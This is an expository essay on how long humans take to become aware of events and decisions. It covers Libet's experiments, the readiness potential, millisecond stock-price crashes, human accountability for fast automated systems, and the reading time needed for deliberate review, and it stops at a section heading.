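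Other evidence favours a late and flexible onset. Rimsky Robert and colleagues showed people a written word for 12 to 48 ms, with strings of symbols before and after it. These strings, or masks, disrupt feedback in the visual areas and usually stop people from seeing the word. About a quarter of a second after the word appeared, participants heard a related or unrelated word, such as "porcupine" or "automaton" after "hedgehog".

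People were better at naming the written word when the spoken word was related to it, even after the researchers corrected for guesses. They were also better at telling whether a written word had appeared at all, but no better at saying whether it was in capitals or whether it was in the upper or lower part of the screen. In one experiment, people who named the word correctly also gave its position correctly 98.5% of the time when the spoken word was unrelated, but only 85.7% when it was related. The related word seems to have made some people aware of what the written word was after the details of its appearance had gone.

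A simpler explanation is that people had glimpsed a few letters and used the spoken word to fill in the rest. If that were the whole explanation, people who named the word should have known its appearance just as well after a related cue, and the order of the two words should not have mattered. In further experiments, the researchers found that a spoken cue helped people to tell whether the written word was in capitals only if the cue came first.

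People did glimpse letters, however, and the effect on naming was weak in one of the first three experiments. Supporters of the feedback theory could also argue that the spoken word restarted feedback among higher areas, where the brain handles meaning. Even if so, people became aware of the written word only after hearing at least part of the spoken one, more than a quarter of a second after the written word appeared. In earlier experiments by members of the same group, directing people's attention to where a faint pattern had been helped them see it even when this was done 400 ms later. How long people take to become aware of an event can therefore depend on what happens after it.

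### Libet's half second and his clock

The idea that awareness lags half a second behind events comes from Benjamin Libet, whose work Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026) review in *Decoding time from space*. Libet and his colleagues sent trains of electrical pulses to the part of the cortex that handles touch. People felt something only if the train lasted at least 500 ms, whereas 50 to 100 ms was enough on the skin.

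The researchers then briefly stimulated people's skin at the moment a train of pulses began. When the train went to the cortex, people felt the skin stimulus first. When it went to a nerve pathway leading to the cortex, they felt the two together, even though this train also had to be long to produce any sensation. Libet concluded that all such sensations take about 500 ms to become conscious, and that people then experience them as having happened when the stimulus began. He called this backwards referral.

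The conclusion remains controversial. Susan Pockett argued that an electrode on the cortex cannot reproduce the organised pattern of activity that a touch on the skin causes. An artificial stimulus may need 500 ms to produce a sensation for reasons that do not apply to an ordinary touch. The experiments measured how long the artificial stimulus must last, which does not by itself establish a delay in awareness of touch, let alone of sight or sound.

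In the 1980s, Libet turned to decisions. His participants watched a dot move round a clock face and moved one of their own hands whenever they felt like it. Afterwards, they reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. He also recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in brain activity that precedes self-initiated movements and that researchers detect by averaging many trials.

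*Action fluency and conscious intention* (Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard, 2026) puts the reported urge about 200 ms before the movement, and the start of the readiness potential some 300 ms before the urge. Libet interpreted the start of the potential as the moment the brain initiated the action, which would mean that the brain had begun the action before the person was aware of intending it.

This conclusion depends on the clock being accurate to a fraction of 300 ms, and clocks of this kind have a long history of error. They grew out of a method for timing stars as they crossed a telescope's view. In 1796, an assistant at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich lost his job because his times differed from the Astronomer Royal's. Han and colleagues describe several sources of error in the later laboratory versions. People tend to remember a moving object as further along its path than it was. Early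 experimenters found that people reported late when the pointer moved fast and early when it moved slowly, and that long practice made their reports later but no more precise.

Researchers can compare the time a person reports for a sound with the true time and correct for the error, but they cannot do this for an intention. An intention may also develop gradually, in which case people have to pick one moment in the process and may not all pick the same one. Some voluntary actions may have no earlier intention to time. Han and colleagues give the example of someone absorbed in a philosophical problem who suddenly gets up and walks across the room.

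People also report when they felt the urge only after they have moved, and the movement can distort their report. Huang and colleagues note that people may place the intention closer to the action than it was. This would make the gap between the start of the readiness potential and awareness seem longer than it was.

### The readiness potential as accumulated noise

Correcting the clock would not rescue Libet's conclusion if the start of the readiness potential is not a decision. Schurger and colleagues proposed that the potential comes largely from random fluctuations in brain activity. In their model, a relative of the drift-diffusion model, the running total triggers a movement when it reaches a threshold. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, use a version that amounts to this:

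Change in *x* per second = *I* − *kx* + noise

Here *x* is the total, *I* is a weak, constant input, and *k* is the rate at which the total leaks away. With their values of *I* = 0.11 and *k* = 0.5, the total would level off at 0.11 / 0.5 = 0.22 without noise, which is below the threshold of 0.298. The constant input therefore brings the person close to moving, but they move only when noise pushes the total over the threshold.

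The smooth build-up comes from the way researchers calculate the potential. They line up the recordings at the moment of movement and average them over the period before it. In the model, the total is always at the threshold just before a movement. Because the total changes gradually, it was usually somewhat lower a moment earlier and lower still before that. The average therefore climbs steadily, even if no single trial does.

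Share prices can produce the same effect. If a price wanders at random and someone averages the weeks before each time it first reached 100, the average will climb smoothly towards 100, even though nothing at the start of the climb caused the price to get there. The climb would look much less significant alongside all the times the price rose to 95 and fell back. Researchers who study only the seconds before a movement likewise leave out the times when brain activity rose and no movement followed.

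If this account is right, the decision to move happens when the total crosses the threshold, near the end of the readiness potential. Gavenas and colleagues cite an argument that a competing model, in which the signal rises steadily with a different slope on each trial, can also reproduce the shape of the potential and the times people wait before moving. But the start of the rise is not a decision in that model either.

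### Choices with and without consequences

Libet's participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, so noise in their brain activity could easily have determined when they moved. A choice between two things that a person values differently should depend on those values instead. If the readiness potential reflects accumulated noise, it should therefore be weak or absent before such a choice.

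Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*. Participants first rated a list of 50 causes. They then saw the names of two non-profit organisations at a time and pressed a left or right key as soon as they had decided between them. In the deliberate blocks, they chose which organisation should receive $1,000. In the arbitrary blocks, each organisation received $500 whichever key they pressed. Both types of block used the same screen and keys, and occasional memory tests gave participants a reason to read the names even when their choice made no difference.

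Pairs were easy when the person had rated one cause much higher than the other, and hard when the ratings were close. The table gives the results for the 18 people in the analysis.

| Choice | Mean response time | Choices that matched earlier ratings | Readiness potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary, easy pair | 0.98 s | 54% | Clear |
| Arbitrary, hard pair | 1.00 s | 49% | Clear |
| Deliberate, easy pair | 2.13 s | 99% | Not detected |
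| Deliberate, hard pair | 2.52 s | 83% | Not detected |

People's response times and choices suggest that they followed the instructions. In the deliberate blocks, they took longer over hard pairs and usually chose the cause they had rated higher. In the arbitrary blocks, difficulty had almost no effect on their speed, and they chose the higher-rated cause at close to the rate expected by chance.

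The potential was clear in the half second before an arbitrary choice, but the voltage before a deliberate choice did not differ reliably from zero. Over the last second, the average downward slope was about seven times as steep before arbitrary choices as before deliberate ones. The downward slope was reliable in 14 of the 18 people before arbitrary choices and in 5 before deliberate ones.

A test can miss a potential that exists, so Maoz and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the presence or absence of a potential. Their first calculation for deliberate choices was inconclusive. When they measured the voltage against a baseline closer to the key press, the data were about three times as likely if there was no potential as if there was one. A separate test of the slope also favoured no effect, by about 3 to 1 for easy pairs and 11 to 1 for hard ones.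 The evidence that the potential differs greatly between the two kinds of choice is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is completely absent before deliberate ones.

Deliberate choices took more than twice as long as arbitrary ones, which might have blurred the readiness potential. To check, the researchers compared each person's faster deliberate choices, which took 1.63 seconds on average, with the same person's slower arbitrary choices, which took 1.40 seconds. The difference in the potential remained. A different brain signal, which marks preparation to move a particular hand, was much the same before both kinds of choice. People were therefore preparing to press a key in both cases, so general preparation for movement cannot explain why the readiness potential appeared in only one.

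Maoz and colleagues reproduced these results with a model of two parallel processes. One compares the values of the options, and the other accumulates noise in the area beneath the electrode. The noise process triggers the press in an arbitrary choice, and the value process triggers it in a deliberate one. The noise process can therefore be at a different level at each deliberate press, so averaging over many deliberate choices gives a slight slope at most.

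The experiment removes a common reason for thinking that considered decisions begin unconsciously, because the readiness potential does not seem to precede them as it precedes arbitrary movements. But the researchers did not ask when people became aware of deciding, partly because they distrusted the clock and partly because watching one can change the size of the potential. They therefore have no evidence that awareness comes earlier or plays a larger part in deliberate choices than in arbitrary ones. They also acknowledge that other unconscious brain activity must precede deliberate choices. And choosing between two charities in about two seconds is very different from weighing a decision for minutes.

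### Asking people before they act

Researchers can avoid relying on memory by interrupting people before they move. Gavenas and colleagues asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press a key whenever they wanted. On some trials, a tone sounded at a random moment, and the students had to hold back the press and say whether they had been preparing to move when they heard it.

The researchers set aside about a quarter of the interrupted trials, those on which a student pressed the key within 200 ms of the tone, because it was probably too late to stop when the tone sounded. On the others, the students could usually give a definite answer. But in the 20 students with a visible readiness potential, brain activity before the tone was much the same whether they answered yes or no. The data were about 11 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

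When the researchers added the trials with unstoppable presses back to the yes answers, a build-up like the readiness potential appeared before the tone. Such trials may explain why some earlier experiments had linked the potential to awareness of an intention. On some trials the students were just about to move, so the build-up does not necessarily mean that they had become aware of a growing intention.

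Computer simulations fitted the results best when they assumed that noise triggered the movements and that the students based their answers on how activity changed in the 200 ms after the tone. If those assumptions are right, asking people whether they were preparing to move helps to shape their answer, and a person who says "yes, I was preparing" may be describing something that became clear only once the tone had drawn their attention to it.

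Huang and colleagues obtained a different result with a more meaningful task. Their 51 participants had a minute to type as many words as they could from a category, such as animals. Sometimes a tone sounded between words, and participants then reported whether they had been about to type the next word and, if so, which one. The researchers used the intervals between uninterrupted words to estimate when the next word would have come. By this estimate, people were aware of an intention more than a second before they would have started typing. In the experiment with brain recordings, activity like the readiness potential was stronger before the tone when people reported an intention.

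The two studies may have measured different things. Someone who has thought of "giraffe" can name what they are about to do, while someone waiting to press a key has only a vague sense of being ready. The typists who answered yes may also have been closer to moving than those who answered no, which would strengthen the brain activity even if that activity were unrelated to awareness.

The measured time of awareness also depends on how participants are asked. Huang and colleagues describe a model by Matsuhashi and Hallett in which people can recognise an intention if asked once preparation passes a lower threshold, but notice it unprompted only after preparation passes a higher one. A participant prompted by a tone can therefore recognise an intention well before one watching Libet's clock would report it, even if the underlying preparation is the same.

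### The delays that can be defended

A defensible estimate is that people start to become aware of a clearly visible event they are attending to about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds after it appears. The lower end rests on the negativity that Hense and colleagues found in people who did not have to report what they saw during the task. The upper end is the latest time that the workspace theory gives for ignition. A figure of 0.1 seconds is probably too early, because it falls at the end of the first sweep, which most researchers regard as unconscious. Researchers still dispute whether awareness starts early or late in the range, so the evidence does not establish that it always takes half a second.

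No single number in the range is right for every case, because people become aware of different aspects of an event at different times. The signs of seeing a face continued after the signs of seeing lines had faded, and some people could identify a word without knowing what it had looked like. Even the 190 ms figure for seeing lines marks when an average difference between groups became large enough to detect, rather than when any particular person saw them.

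The range also does not cover people whose attention is elsewhere. The 32 people who were counting rectangles and had not been told about the face never reported seeing it, even though it appeared in front of them repeatedly. An operator in that position may never become aware of an event, which would leave no delay to measure.

The evidence does not support a standard delay between making a decision and becoming aware of it. The intentions people report come about 0.2 seconds before movement with Libet's clock and more than a second before it in the typing task. Calculating the delay in awareness from these intervals would also require knowing when the decision was made.

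Libet's 300 ms delay between decision and awareness depends on placing the decision at the start of the readiness potential. Maoz and colleagues expect their model to describe brain activity only up to 0.1 or 0.2 seconds before the key press, which is roughly when the model's total would cross the threshold. If that crossing is the decision, it comes at about the same time as the urge Libet's participants reported, or slightly later, so there is no delay. Difficulty also affects when people report deciding. In an experiment by Kang and colleagues, which Han and colleagues describe, people judged which way a group of dots was moving and reported reaching a decision earlier when the direction was easier to see.

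Someone setting a decision window should not add any of these delays to a measured response time. If people take 2.5 seconds to choose between two charities, that time already includes becoming aware of the names. If awareness of a light starts as late as 0.3 seconds after it comes on, a person who presses a button at 0.2 seconds has responded before being aware of it.

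## Judging the claim that a machine decided before anyone was aware

An airbag has to inflate before the driver hits the steering wheel. According to *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018), its control unit uses sensor readings to determine whether to trigger the airbag within 15 to 30 ms of the start of a crash. The driver takes at least 200 ms to become aware of the crash, and by then the airbag has already fired.

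It is tempting to conclude from cases like this that no human being decided what happened. The argument has four steps:

1. A person takes at least a fifth of a second to become aware of an event.
2. The machine finishes its act sooner than that.
3. The act is therefore over before anyone is aware of it.
4. So no human decided it.

A machine "decides", in this argument, when it selects one action rather than another. It does not have to be aware of anything itself.

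The two times show that the act is over before anyone is aware of it, as long as both are measured from the same moment. But they don't show what people knew beforehand. A trading program may sell shares within a millisecond of a price change, too fast for the trader who runs it to be aware of the sale as it happens. The trader may still have expected the sale after watching the market fall all afternoon.

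The conclusion that no human decided requires three more premises. The first is that people decide something only if they are aware of deciding it. The second is that the decision must fall between the signal and the act. The third is that choosing in advance how a machine will respond to a type of situation does not count as deciding what it does in each case. Without limits, these premises would also imply that nobody decides to catch mice with a mousetrap, because the trap snaps shut before anyone could be aware of the mouse.

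### Price changes that last milliseconds

The best-known evidence of machines acting faster than people can respond comes from the stock market. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for very fast changes. They released the study as a preprint in 2012, titled *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, and published it in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

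"Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time" defines an extreme event as at least ten consecutive moves in a share's price in the same direction, with a total change of more than 0.8%. It reports 18,520 such events shorter than 1.5 seconds, or about 14 per trading day across all the shares. In one event, a share lost 14% of its price in 25 ms. In another, a share gained 26% in the same time. About ten times as many events lasted 100 to 200 ms as lasted 900 to 1,000 ms.

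The researchers then examined the sizes of the events. Over longer periods, price changes tend to follow a power law, which means doubling the size of a change makes it rarer by a fixed factor, whatever the starting size. Events that lasted more than a second fitted a power law well, but the fit broke down as the researchers included shorter events. They put the boundary at about 650 ms for crashes and 950 ms for upward spikes, and interpret it as the duration below which people are too slow to take part and only machines trade.

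Their model explains why a market of machines would be less stable. Each trader uses rules that respond to the last *m* price movements, and there are 2^(*m*+1) possible rules. When people take part, there is time to use a lot of information, so *m* is large. If *m* is 9, there are 1,024 rules, and a hundred traders will seldom act on the same one. A very fast program has to be simple, so *m* is small. If *m* is 3, there are only 16 rules, with about six traders to each, and these traders tend to buy or sell together. Johnson calls such a group a "cyber mob" in *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), a University of Miami press release. Quadrupling the number of traders would make price swings about four times as large when many traders share each rule, but only about twice as large when few do.

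The model reproduces the pattern in the price data, but those data do not identify the traders, so a change in the pattern at 650 ms does not show whether people or programs placed the orders on either side of it. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible and that choosing between them may require knowing who the traders were.

The limit of 1.5 seconds is also too long for some of the claims about these events. A trader who was ready to sell could respond during an event that lasted a second, so 18,520 is not a count of events too fast for any human response.

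### The source of the 650 milliseconds

Johnson and colleagues use chess to link the boundary for crashes to human abilities. They write that a grandmaster takes about 650 ms just to realise that her king is in checkmate, before she makes a move. They cite two sources for this: a report by T. Liukkonen on human reaction times in control systems and a book by the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma on how chess players think.

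The number probably comes from an experiment that Saariluoma reported in 1984. *Checking Chess Checks with Chunks* (Smith, Gobet and Lane, 2009) describes the experiment. Eight people looked at positions containing only a white king and one black piece, and had to decide as quickly as possible whether the king was in check. Two were beginners, three were unrated amateurs, two were experts and one was a grandmaster. The grandmaster took about a third of the beginners' average time, and about 3% of all the participants' answers were wrong.

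Smith and colleagues plot the human times on a graph but do not give the exact figures. Their computer simulation of the strongest player took 606 ms, and all their simulated times were within 200 ms of the human times, so about 650 ms is plausible for the grandmaster.

If this is the source, the experiment measured something different from what Johnson and colleagues describe. A king is in check if a piece is attacking it, but in checkmate only if it also has no escape. Recognising checkmate on a full board is harder than recognising check with two pieces. The measured time also seems to have included pressing a key. Smith and colleagues allow 200 ms in their simulation for the initial reaction and the key press together, whereas Johnson and colleagues present the 650 ms as the time needed before any movement.

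The figure would also be one grandmaster's typical time on one task, so it is a poor lower limit for other people doing other tasks. A trader who has already decided to sell when the price drops has a simpler task than the chess player and could respond much sooner, while a trader who wants to know why the price dropped could need several minutes. The match between the chess figure and the boundary for crashes is therefore weak evidence that the boundary marks a human limit. The boundary for spikes does not match the chess figure. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because most traders own shares and so feel no need to hurry when prices rise, but they did not test this.

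### Other explanations of the price changes

*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) attributes the events to American market rules and the division of trading among many exchanges. A set of rules called Regulation NMS requires brokers and exchanges to respect the best price available on any exchange, but it protects only the best price on each one. Traders can use an intermarket sweep order to trade immediately on several exchanges, and can trade past the best price on an exchange to the worse prices behind it.

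Suppose buyers on one exchange are bidding for 100 shares at each cent from $10.00 down to $9.90. A person could spend an hour deciding to sell 1,100 shares, and that single order could then fill all eleven bids in milliseconds. The price would fall ten times in a row and by 1% in total, which meets Johnson and colleagues' definition of an extreme event.

The timing gives some support to this explanation. N. Katherine Hayles, in *The Cognitive Nonconscious and Automated Trading Algorithms*, cites counts by the market-data company Nanex of 254 such crashes in 2006, 2,576 in 2007, when the rules were coming into force, and 4,065 in 2008. But the financial crisis was also unsettling markets in 2007 and 2008, so we can't separate the two causes using the counts alone.

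*Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) attributes at least 60% of the events in 2007 and 2008 to large market orders. A market order is an instruction to trade immediately at the best available price. "Large" here describes the order's effect on the price, so an order for a modest number of shares can count as large if few people are offering to trade.

*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), a later paper from the same group, covers 100 heavily traded American shares in each of two years. It reports 526 events shorter than 1.5 seconds in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January alone, mostly in the shares of American Airlines. The researchers link them to a short squeeze, in which a rising price forces traders who had bet on a fall to buy shares, which pushes the price up further.

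Most of the events came soon after the main trading session opened or closed, when orders are building up or draining away. The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event, and the largest price jumps tended to follow a small volume of trading. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a brief shortage of orders. Traders cancel their standing offers, and the next market order pushes the price across the gap left behind. People and programs can both cancel offers and place market orders, so this explanation does not depend on which of them did.

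The researchers lacked the full record of orders, so they inferred the role of cancellations, and they do not rule out other causes. They cite an estimate that algorithms handled 92% of American share trading by volume in 2019. But the patterns they found in 2021 were similar to those in 2007 and 2008, when people did more of the trading. This counts against the idea that the events happen because human traders have disappeared, although Johnson and colleagues could reply that people were already absent from the fastest trading in 2007.

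Under all these explanations, a price can collapse and settle before anyone is aware of it. Whether a human decision set off the collapse depends on who placed and cancelled the orders, which can't be determined from how long the collapse lasted.

### What follows from the difference in speed

Sandberg distinguishes two problems that can arise when computers become much faster. A cybernetic gap is a difference in speed between a computation and the means of controlling it. An ethical gap is a difference in speed between a computation and human life, which makes it hard for people to set the goals it should serve.

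An airbag fires far too fast for the driver to intervene, but this is not a serious problem, because dedicated electronics could already keep up with a crash in the early 1970s and engineers have had decades to discuss when an airbag should fire. In a market, by contrast, someone watching a share cannot correct a fall that lasts 25 ms, and new trading methods may spread before regulators understand them well enough to judge whether they are desirable. A faster automatic control can narrow the cybernetic gap, but people still have to choose what the control should protect.

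Speed can also lead a system to act on poor information. Sandberg describes a jump in oil prices in October 2013, after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War, which had taken place 40 years earlier. Trading programs that stopped to check what the tweet meant would have lost their advantage over the others. Once the price was moving, even a trader who knew the tweet was about a past war had a reason to follow the market.

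Hayles, a professor of literature, uses the term "cognitive nonconscious" for processes in brains and machines that handle information and adapt to it without awareness. She argues that trading firms deliberately exclude people from the moment of trading because programs can exploit time differences that people cannot. People may set up the systems, she writes, but "they are not in control of how they operate, evolve, and mutate".

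She relies partly on Johnson and colleagues for her view that the system's own dynamics make crashes inevitable, so the rival explanations weaken that part of her argument. In her account of the flash crash of May 2010, which took minutes, people did intervene. Alarmed traders had time to switch off their computers, but doing so left fewer buyers and made the fall worse rather than giving them control of the market.

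Hayles still sees decisions for people to make. She wants humanities scholars to learn how finance works and join the debate about what markets are for, including questions of fairness and social responsibility. In her later book *Unthought*, discussed in Electronic Book Review's *Algorithm, Thought, and the Humanities*, she describes drones as part of "cognitive assemblages" that can also include commanders, lawyers and presidential staff. People help make such an assemblage's decisions, even if the machine performs the last step alone.

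In a 2016 lecture published in *Nanjing Lectures 2016–2019* (2020), the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler argued that digital automata "have succeeded in bypassing the deliberative functions of the mind", and that this has produced a "systemic stupidity" among consumers and speculators. He saw this as part of a long loss of knowledge, in which industrial machines had taken away workers' knowledge of how to make things, mass media had taken away consumers' knowledge of how to live, and full automation was now making theoretical knowledge seem obsolete.

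Stiegler's claim is about what happens to deliberation in whole societies over many years, so a reaction time measured in milliseconds can neither support nor refute it. Hayles objects that his theory suits books better than programs. Books store memories and do nothing until someone reads them, but a trading program can act without human involvement once it is running.

Other scholars doubt that people are as helpless as some of these accounts imply. *Cognition in High-frequency Trading* (2018) challenges media theorists who argue that computers exploit a "missing half-second" in human perception. The evidence on awareness does not establish that delay. According to the article, traders know that consciousness is slow and develop ways of staying aware that take this into account. The article also argues that competition and the necessary "stupidity" of the algorithms limit how far firms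 can automate the market.

### Four versions of the claim

"The machine decided before anyone was aware" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence. The table applies each meaning to an airbag and to a one-second fall in a share price.

| The machine acted before anyone could... | Human time to compare | Airbag | One-second price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive the event | 0.2–0.5 s for awareness | True | False for someone watching |
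| React to it | About 0.2 s for an expected signal | True | False for someone prepared |
| Deliberate about it | Seconds to minutes or more | True during the crash | True for most questions |
| Make an accountable decision about it | No fixed time | False | Depends on earlier decisions |

The claim about perception is easy to defend for the airbag and for a price fall of 25 ms, because signals from the eye do not reach the visual cortex in that time. For an act that lasts 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, the claim is uncertain. Beyond half a second, it is usually false for someone paying attention to a clear signal. Someone looking elsewhere may miss an event that lasts an hour, but not because of the machine's speed.

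To show that nobody could have reacted to an event, one has to compare its duration with the fastest human response times. The fastest reliable eye movements begin after little more than 0.1 seconds. A trader's order also has to reach the exchange, so even a quick button press may be too late. People can react to a signal before they become aware of it, so an event can be too short for awareness but long enough for a trained response.

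People can be fully aware of what is happening and still not have time to deliberate. Sandberg's example is nuclear missiles, which take about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington but only about five between Islamabad and Delhi. Five minutes is more than a thousand times as long as a simple reaction, but it leaves leaders very little time to find out whether a launch was an accident and agree on a response. Anyone who claims that people had no time to deliberate therefore has to estimate how long the particular question takes to think through, which can't be worked out from a reaction time.

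The time a machine took to act cannot prove that it acted before anyone made an accountable decision. The evidence has to come from what people did earlier: who put the system into use, what they allowed it to do, what they knew about its likely effects and whether they could have stopped it. A slow system can also produce a result that nobody decided on. Hayles describes two online booksellers whose programs each set a price based on the other's. One charged 1.27 times its rival's price and the other charged 0.998 times, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. The price of a book about flies eventually passed $23 million. Neither seller had decided to ask for that much, though the increases took days and both had plenty of time to notice.

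Responsibility is harder to trace when many systems interact. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* reviews reports on the flash crash of 2010 and a brief disruption of the US government debt market in October 2014. Interactions among algorithms made it difficult to isolate any one firm's part, and the US Treasury's report on the 2014 event found no clear single cause. But every firm had chosen to run its programs, so the difficulty of assigning responsibility afterwards does not prove that nobody made a relevant decision.

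### Fast human actions and earlier human decisions

One reply to the argument is that people also act before they are aware. Libet's experiments are poor evidence for this, but fast responses are better. In *Playing chess unconsciously*, Kiesel, Kunde and colleagues (2009) found that chess experts could process whether a position contained a check even when they were not aware of seeing the position. The unseen position affected how they responded to the next one, an effect called priming.

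This reply refutes the premise that people must be aware of each of their acts as it begins. A goalkeeper's save is still the goalkeeper's act, even if it starts before the goalkeeper is aware of the shot. But the reply does not show that a machine's act is a human one. The save comes from the goalkeeper's own training and aims, and the goalkeeper can explain it, regret it or practise to do better. A machine's act needs some other connection to a person before anyone can call it that person's decision.

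The chess study also suggests that even an expert's ability to respond quickly and without awareness may not extend to situations that practice did not cover. The experts showed no priming for positions that were simpler but uncommon, and Kiesel and colleagues conclude that long practice had given them visual memories of familiar patterns.

The other reply is that a designer or operator made the decision earlier. This is a good answer for the airbag. The driver had no time to decide, but engineers had years to foresee the type of crash, choose the conditions for firing and test the result. Sandberg makes a similar point about fast-moving crises, where people may have no time to think carefully but can still start "cached" actions they planned beforehand.

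An earlier decision covers only what the people who made it could reasonably foresee and had the authority to choose. It therefore covers a market crash much less well than the firing of an airbag. A firm decides how its own program will trade, but a crash may result from hundreds of programs and people responding to one another. *A new sociology of humans and machines* argues that the collective outcomes of such systems cannot be deduced from the behaviour of the people or the machines alone. A share can therefore lose 14% of its price in 25 ms without anyone having decided that it should, even though people had authorised every program that took part.

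The firms are still partly responsible for the result. They may not be able to predict a particular crash, but they have known since 2010 that such crashes happen, and they can limit how much and how quickly their programs sell. Setting no limits is also a decision, and people at the firm had much longer than 25 ms to consider it.

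## Estimating how long deliberation takes and what is lost when it is cut short

A reviewer who decides a case from a written summary needs at least enough time to read it. A designer can estimate that minimum without any theory of how people think. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined the results of 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 500-word summary takes just over two minutes. Many writers still quote an older figure of 300 words a minute, which would make the estimate almost half a minute too short.

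Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute. Speed depends on the text as well as the reader. In an experiment that Brysbaert cites, people read easy texts at 262 words a minute and difficult ones at 182. In *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, Brysbaert and Vantieghem (2023) timed 94 Dutch-speaking adults on short texts, and the slowest read 129 words a minute.

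| Reader or text | Words a minute | Time for 500 words |
|---|---|---|
| Fast end of the usual adult range | 300 | 1 min 40 s |
| Average adult | 238 | 2 min 6 s |
| Average for difficult texts in one experiment | 182 | 2 min 45 s |
| Slow end of the usual adult range | 175 | 2 min 51 s |
| Slowest of the 94 Dutch speakers | 129 | 3 min 53 s |

A minimum review time should be based on the slower reading speeds in the table, and even those may be too fast for some reviewers. Most participants in the 190 studies were university students, and Brysbaert left out studies in which people read to memorise facts. People also read more slowly in a second language.

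The time a reviewer spends on a case can also show that they did not read it. Someone who approves an unfamiliar 500-word summary after 25 seconds would have had to read 1,200 words a minute to finish it. Brysbaert cites a review of speed reading which concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. The approval may still be correct, for example if the first line contained the one fact that mattered. A reviewer who kept the summary open for three minutes had time to read it but may not have weighed it.

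### Experts who recognise the answer

An expert may need very little extra time to decide after assessing a case. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 American fire officers about 32 difficult incidents. The officers had 23 years of experience on average. The researchers identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. According to the officers, 78% of these decisions took less than a minute.

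In about four fifths of the decisions, the officer saw the situation as a familiar type and did what usually works for that type. The officers compared two or more options in fewer than 12%. Klein and colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. In this model, experts may mentally rehearse an action before carrying it out, but they choose it mainly by recognizing the situation.

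One fire officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the centre of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong, and the floor collapsed within a minute of their leaving. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the combination of heat, sound and the water's effect was unusual for a house fire.

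The officers were slower when they did not recognise the situation. Leaving aside a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for a week, they made 92% of recognition-based decisions in under a minute. When they had to compare options or devise a new one, they took less than a minute in only 8 of 17 cases. All nine decisions that took more than five minutes came from the pumping station, where the local firefighters had never experienced anything similar and often had to consult one another.

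These times are rough, because the officers were recalling events that were sometimes years old, and the researchers counted answers such as "immediately" as less than a minute. The officers also rarely felt that they had made a decision, so the interviewers sometimes had to suggest what the alternatives might have been. A more serious problem for setting a decision window is that Klein and colleagues studied how the officers decided but not how often they were right, so there is no way to tell whether another minute would have helped.

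### Whether experts also need to calculate

Chess players' decisions are easier to check, because computer programs now play far better than any person and can rate every move. Games are also played with clocks, so researchers do not have to rely on players' memories of how long they thought.

*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) compared players' ratings with their results in blitz chess, where each player had five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. The blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in ratings. This suggests that differences between strong and weak players come largely from fast processes such as recognition, since blitz leaves little time to work through possible moves.

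But Burns's comparison only shows how well players do relative to each other. If every player made twice as many mistakes in blitz, the same people would still tend to win, and their results would match their ratings just as closely. To estimate what is lost when people have less time, we need to know how much worse each player's own decisions get.

Researchers had a similar dispute about Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, describe a study by Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon of matches in which Kasparov played several strong opponents at once and so had less time for each move. His performance fell from 2750 to 2646 on the usual rating scale, where beginners score below 1000 and grandmasters above 2500. Gobet and Simon thought this drop was small enough to show that he relied mainly on recognition. Critics replied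 that it would have taken him from first place in the world to about sixtieth.

Moxley and colleagues tested the value of extra thought more directly, in an experiment that Vidulich and Tsang describe. Players had five minutes to find the best move in a position and thought aloud as they worked. The researchers compared the first move each player mentioned with the move they finally chose. The stronger players kept their first idea 73% of the time in easy positions but only 22% of the time in difficult ones. Both stronger and weaker players ended up with better moves than they had started with, especially in the difficult positions.

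Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, object that players in such experiments usually spend a couple of minutes getting to know the position before they mention any move. The "first" move may therefore already involve some deliberation, which makes it a poor measure of intuition. This is a good objection to using the experiment to compare intuition with calculation, but it doesn't weaken the case for giving people time. If the players had already thought for a while before mentioning a move, further thought improved even an answer they had considered.

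The benefit of extra time also depends on the kind of problem. According to *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), less skilled players had more trouble with tactical positions, which depend on short-term consequences, than with strategic ones, and time pressure increased the difference.

A player who moves fast may still have deliberated. In *How fast can you think?*, published by Oxford University Press, a philosopher describes asking four strong players to think aloud during games in which each player had one minute in total. They talked quickly and almost nonstop about possible moves and replies, and felt they had played about as well as usual. The test was small and informal, and the players may have been explaining moves they had already chosen. Still, it gives reason to doubt that deliberation has to take minutes. An expert who knows which two or three possibilities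 matter can compare them in seconds.

### The same grandmasters with less time

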